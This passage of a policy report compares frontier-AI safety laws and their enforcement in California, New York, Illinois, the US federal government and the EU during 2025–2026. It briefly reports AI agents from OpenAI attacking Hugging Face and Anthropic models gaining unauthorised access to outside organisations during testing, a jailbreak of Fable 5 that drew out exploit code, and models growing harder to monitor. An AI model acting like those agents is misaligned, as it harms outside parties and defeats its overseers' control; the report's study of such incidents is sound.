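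The ban on false statements is stricter than anything comparable in SB 1047. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. An honest mistake is not a violation if the statement was reasonable at the time. A safety claim in a blog post or an interview can therefore have legal consequences even if the claim does not appear in the framework.

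Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek the $1 million fine, and only against large developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Newsom's veto message had called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but a fine of this size is hardly severe for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

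For ordinary breaches, SB 53's fine is easier to impose than SB 1047's main penalty would have been. If a developer skipped a test it had promised to run and nothing went wrong, it could owe up to $1 million under SB 53, but SB 1047's main penalty would not have applied unless the lapse posed an imminent threat. After a disaster, SB 1047 could have imposed a much larger penalty. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost the developer up to $100 million, 100 times the maximum under SB 53.

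### How New York and Illinois went further

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table compares them with the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
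|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2025, had Newsom signed it | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| **Safety standard** | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, "in detail" | The developer's own framework |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
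| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's main addition is a regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to SB 53 but also gave the state's Department of Financial Services wide powers to make rules. A new office within the department will hold those powers, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier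 AI Models* (2026).

That office could require more than SB 53 does. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to get the office's agreement to report its internal risks less often than every three months, whereas California lets the developer set its own schedule. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers must also file disclosure statements and pay assessments that cover the cost of administering the law.

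Illinois requires the outside audits that California and New York left out. Advocates had pushed for them in both states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's requirement was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The report adds that the technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill fiercely, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

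Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

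The Illinois audits will be narrower than those in SB 1047. The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish, report and follow its framework, but does not have to say whether the framework is any good. Illinois officials are also entitled only to the redacted report, while SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full one.

It is also uncertain who will conduct the audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure to audit frontier developers credibly. Illinois has left about a year and a half for an auditing profession to develop. That may be too little time, but companies have little reason to build auditing businesses before a law creates customers for them.

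### What the veto cost, and what survived

California lost less time than the dates of the two bills suggest. SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, a year before those of SB 53, but its main penalty would have applied only to violations from January 2026, when SB 53 came into force. The delay to audits is longer, because California would have required them from 2026 and the first compulsory ones will now take place in Illinois, in 2028 at the earliest.

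The loss of a substantive standard matters more. In SB 53 the legislature still says that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the introductory findings, which bind nobody. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply fully. It is hard to judge how much protection SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would have given, because no court ever interpreted the phrase for a frontier model, and the first cases might have taken years. Other laws also provide some of the same protection. People injured by a negligent developer can sue under ordinary tort law, and the attorney general can seek court orders under general unfair-competition law, as he has against OpenAI.

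California has no substitute for the outside verification that SB 1047 would have required. SB 53 requires no audits and creates no programme of inspections. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Developers may redact what they publish but must keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the right to see the full text on request, and SB 53 does not. For these reasons, critics say the state has no systematic way to check compliance.

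Whistleblowers, journalists and watchdog groups could still expose breaches. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. But SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Some of this depends on how officials use their powers, and Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both annual reports must be anonymised and aggregated, so the public will not learn from them which developers were involved.

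## What did the US federal government withdraw in 2025, and what does it enforce now?

State laws matter so much here because Congress has never passed a safety law for frontier models. The one binding federal duty was a reporting requirement that President Biden created by executive order in 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. That duty was weaker than critics often imply when they treat its revocation as the end of federal enforcement. In June 2026, the Trump administration also forced a developer to take two models offline, which Biden's administration had never done.

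### What existed before January 2025

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military applications. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

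The duty was only to report. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to share the results of any tests it had run for dangers such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, but the order did not require it to run any. A company could have found that its model helped amateurs make a pathogen, reported this to Commerce along with any steps it had taken in response, and released the model the next day.

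The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes as a Cold War law for ensuring the nation's defence. A White House spokesperson said the mandate would be enforceable, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. But the government is not publicly known to have penalized any developer for failing to report, and no court decided whether a defence law could support an ongoing duty to disclose safety tests of commercial software.

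The other federal arrangement was a set of voluntary agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the testing and did not include other frontier developers. The agreements also gave the institute no power to block a release.

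### What the administration changed in 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His officials wanted to speed up American AI, and some distrusted the companies that were asking for regulation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, argued that the leading labs wanted safety rules so complicated that younger competitors could not comply, as Kahn and Forlini recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). This is a danger of licensing schemes but was a weak argument against Biden's order, since few start-ups could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

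In May 2025 the administration also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule set country-by-country caps on chip exports and would have created an export category for model weights.

The AI Safety Institute still operates under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from safety, meaning making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Consistent with that shift, CAISI now tests models mainly for their national security implications. CSIS reports that CAISI kept the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, so voluntary federal testing now covers more developers than it did under Biden.

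The administration put more effort into stopping the states from regulating. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill, included a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The plan also called for research on controlling AI and for federal evaluation of security risks in frontier models, but it placed no duties on developers.

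On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objects that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and claims that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to block it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and preempt existing and future state AI laws.

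Litigation can weaken a state law before a final ruling, as it did in Colorado. xAI sued over the state's AI law, and in April 2026 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing it while xAI's request for an injunction was pending. In May the governor signed a much narrower version, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). But Colorado's law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risks. Illinois still adopted its frontier law seven months after the December order.

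### How much binding force was lost?

Legally, the federal government gave up little that bound frontier developers on safety, because Biden's order required them only to report truthfully, not to take precautions. It did lose the right to hear about large training runs while companies were still planning them, which could have helped a government that wanted to act. SB 53 does not fully replace this right, because the summaries that developers send California need not cover their training plans.

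The larger loss was of possible future rules. Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-team testing, which Congress or a regulator might later have made compulsory. Developers that had written their frameworks expecting regulation could now plan for its absence, and Anthropic later cited the political climate as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. This effect may have been real, but it is hard to measure. It cannot explain gaps that already existed in 2024, and comparing developers' safeguards before and after January 2025 would reveal little about enforcement, since no federal rule required those safeguards in either period.

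### The voluntary order of June 2026

Federal policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett talked about a process for releasing models to the public only after they had been "proven safe". An early outline of an executive order would have given the government 90 days with each powerful new model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

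The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets no consequence for a developer that declines, or for one whose model does badly in the tests. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

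The section on frontier models also cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. This clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, so they kept the powers Congress had already given them. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5, with more safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model without an export licence. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users'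 nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials were understandably alarmed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger protections. If those protections had a serious flaw, a delay of a few days could have allowed attacks whose damage a later fine would not undo.

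Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the evidence and the procedure. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. No developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get past its safeguards), so the company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic later tested several older and weaker models, and all of them could write the same exploit.

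The legal basis was uncertain too. Export rules allow Commerce to tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public, and the legal site Lawfare considered this route at least plausible at first glance. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay also doubts that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis under the export category for model weights, but the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created it.

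Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence and for the criteria it would use to restore access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte et al., 2026), also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

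The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power for testing and research, and expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

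The directive had most of the elements of enforcement: Amazon had detected a problem, Commerce claimed the authority to act, and the consequence was immediate. But it did not enforce a duty that Anthropic could have known about beforehand. The company produced a new safeguard within weeks, which supports the view that developers respond to compulsion. It is less clear that this made the public safer, if weaker models could already do the same things. Because Commerce published no standard, other developers could learn little from the episode except to stay on good terms with the government.

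### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a softer version of the same pressure two weeks later, when two White House offices asked it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company released the model widely on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

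OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and no law required it to agree, but it had just seen a rival lose its newest models overnight. Kahn and Forlini report that the government denies running a licensing regime in practice, but for those few weeks the arrangement worked much like one, without a statute or published criteria. It also covered only release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was one of the two models behind July's attack on Hugging Face, and a check on who may use a model after launch does not prevent an escape during internal testing.

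### How consumer law can reach a safety promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI developers without an AI-specific law, because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A developer's false claim that it tests dangerous models in a sealed environment could be deceptive if it helped win customers.

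However, a broken promise is not always a deception. The FTC's clearest targets are companies that never meant to keep a promise, or that quietly stopped keeping it while still advertising it. A company that openly announces a weaker policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is harder to pursue because customers can read the new terms. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. After a first deception, it can obtain an order against the company, which can make a voluntary promise binding, and then seek penalties if the company violates the order.

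In an earlier investigation of OpenAI, the FTC asked for the company's public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures of their risks, and its research into what consumers understood, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. With these documents, investigators could compare what OpenAI said with what customers believed and what was true. The FTC remained active during the federal retreat, and in September 2025 its commissioners voted 3–0 to demand information from seven chatbot companies, including how they limited harm to children and enforced their own rules.

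The FTC's current inquiry is closer to frontier safety. On 14 October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The FTC has not so far shown that either company deceived anyone, but it can compel documents and sworn answers about safety practices.

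### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In one case, the government used its power to pressure a developer to loosen its own limits. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

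The government has a serious argument that a military must know its tools will work when it needs them, and Anthropic designs and updates Claude. There is also a democratic objection to letting a private supplier decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the dispute is more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about those two uses.

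But a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else. The designation went further by keeping Claude out of other contractors' work for the department. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, the Pentagon had some reason to worry about reliability, but Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on them. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing authorized work.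 On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

These limits were part of Anthropic's terms of use, not its framework for catastrophic risks, so the case offers little evidence about why developers skip safety tests. But it does show that outside power does not always push developers to keep their promises. Anthropic lost government business for keeping this one, and developers considering a similar limit now have some idea of what they could lose.

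### Where Congress stands after the elections

The federal government still has power over AI developers. In 2026 the administration used export controls and informal requests to limit the spread of models with strong hacking abilities, and it used procurement law to punish a developer for restricting military use. The FTC is using consumer law to examine safety claims. None of these powers requires a developer to have a safety framework, and only the FTC could directly use its power against a company that misled customers about following one.

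Congress could create such a duty but had not done so by early December 2026. Proposals before it in July included the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent, so the new majority could learn more about developers' practices well before it can pass a law regulating them.

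## Whom does the EU code of practice bind, and who checks?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Congress has not passed a similar requirement. Most of these developers also signed the code of practice, a separate, voluntary document that describes one way to meet the Act's requirements. The Act still binds companies that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. The AI Office checks compliance and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. By early December 2026 the office had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against any of them.

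### The duties in the Act

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose AI models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Providers must document how they built the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The safety duties are in Article 55, which covers only models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm large enough to spread across the EU. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, although the European Commission is reviewing that figure. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties, according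 to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Article 55 does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk is acceptable. The Act left that detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55.

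### The safety chapter, step by step

Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory first writes a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires. The framework must describe how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks and when during development it will run extra tests. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next level of danger. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days, whereas California's officials have no right to see one. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

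The code leaves developers less choice in the next step, identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The Meta framework in METR's comparison would have been incomplete under the code because it left out loss of control and manipulation. SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risk but would not have required Meta to consider manipulation.

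The signatory then has to evaluate the model against each risk. Under the chapter, evaluations should use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule the risk out. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The signatory chooses these evaluators, but the requirement still goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside testing.

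The developer has the most freedom at the fourth step, where it decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the commitment reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories set their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. They usually define these criteria as tiers of capability. They must justify the tiers to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for error.

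Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One company's biological weapons tier starts when a model can give a novice useful help, and the other's starts when a model can give an expert help that no textbook contains. With the same test results, the first company might have to add safeguards or stop, while the second could carry on. Both would be following their own criteria, so the AI Office could object only by arguing that the second company's justification was inadequate.

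If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may proceed only after reducing it. The law firm BCLP's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages. For security, the signatory sets its own goal by naming the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside criminals and company insiders, but each signatory judges for itself whether to expect state-backed thieves.

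The signatory sends the AI Office a model report before placing the model on the EU market. The report sets out the risks the signatory found, the tests it ran and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. In some cases the signatory can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. The office does not have to approve the report, so a company can launch while officials are still reading it.

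After release, the signatory must report serious incidents. It has two days if a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines, like SB 53's, start only when the developer finds out.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

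xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*, the company supported the parts that promote safety but thought that other requirements would badly harm innovation and that the copyright terms were too broad. It therefore has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta rejected all three chapters. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that the company said the code would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The complaint that it goes beyond the Act has some substance, because the Act has no provisions on risk tiers or safety margins. But a company that dislikes the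 code's interpretation of Article 55 still needs its own interpretation of that article.

When the Commission checks a company that has signed the code, it will focus on whether the company follows the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that has not signed must show that its own methods of complying with the Act are adequate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that such a company can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which is another small reason to sign.

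The Commission can find that a company has breached Article 55 even if the company has signed the code. Departing from the code is not an offence in itself, since fines punish breaches of the Act. The code matters legally because it gives officials a detailed standard for judging whether a company has met a vague duty.

### Where the Act's reach runs out

For the first year, the AI Office could request information but could not compel it. The Commission planned to rely partly on a panel of independent scientists who could send it formal alerts about dangerous models, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But in late July 2026 the Commission said the panel had only recently held its first meeting, so the scientists can have done little to make up for the office's lack of power. The office relied mainly on conversation,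 and Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative.

Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm WSGR. This extension matters less at the frontier each month because developers replace their leading models so often, but it matters more for open models, which people can keep using for years after the developer has replaced them.

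It is unclear whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. Its duties attach to models that a provider places on the EU market, and a company that never sells a model can argue that it has not placed it on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, partly supports that argument by stating that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties themselves, so this one does not settle the question. The code is clearer about models that a company intends to sell, because its signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release.

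A further exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It lets a university or start-up experiment without first setting up a compliance department. But it also exempts a stage when some of the most serious risks may arise, since a capable model can cause damage during a test, as OpenAI's did.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained enforcement powers. It can demand documents and information and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. To impose a fine, the Commission must find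 that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

A company under investigation can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as an FTC order can make a voluntary promise enforceable. For example, if a developer offered to have outsiders test every new model and the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could be fined for later refusing.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts investigations. Evaluators may ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

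The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

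The office can get help from the 60-member scientific panel or hire outside evaluators, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with a provider in the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the evaluation's independence, but it could count against some of the people with the most relevant experience, because frontier developers also hire outside testers.

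The AI Office prefers to talk to providers before using its new powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue fails. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, and engineers may explain a problem more frankly in a meeting than in a letter checked by lawyers. But outsiders cannot see what the office asked for or whether a company agreed.

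In 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act through an amending package, the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists both delays. The package did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date when enforcement of those duties began.

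### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. The total number of recipients is therefore a little misleading as a measure of safety enforcement.

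Those developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the developers. She told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so a company that received no request was not necessarily under less scrutiny.

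In September the Commission's tone hardened. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the Commission was investigating two sets of incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents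 had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

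Any such case would run into the research exemption, because the incidents happened during tests. Commission officials argue that the exemption no longer protects a company once an escaped agent harms people or organisations outside the lab, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lawyers Constantin cites disagree. The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it may matter whether each model was already on sale when it escaped. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, in the same month.

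Timing could also make a fine harder to justify, because the attack took place in July, after the duties had begun to apply but before the Commission had the power to impose fines for breaches. The Commission might have to show that a failure of risk assessment or security continued into August, when that power began.

### A weak regime or a strong one?

Sceptics can point out that the EU still takes much on trust. Developers set their own risk tiers, choose their own evaluators and write their own model reports. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has also not publicly used any formal power beyond asking questions.

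Enforcement may also be slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

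The case that the regime is strong rests on what the Commission could do next. No American state's AI law lets it inspect a frontier model's weights or fine a developer on the scale the Commission can. The US Commerce Department acted faster against Fable 5, but without a published standard. The Commission has a statute written for these models, a published code to judge them by, and authority over any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. On paper, no other government has a stronger legal check on the safety practices of the leading American developers.

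Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission asking for information and publishing preliminary findings, well before any fine. If AI developers react the same way, the requests since August may already have had some effect. But the escapes make an awkward first case, because the Commission could lose on the research exemption without a court considering whether a developer's risk tiers were adequate. A case about a model already on sale, whose developer had set its tiers too high, would test the code more directly.

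## How well did developers keep promises that nobody could enforce?

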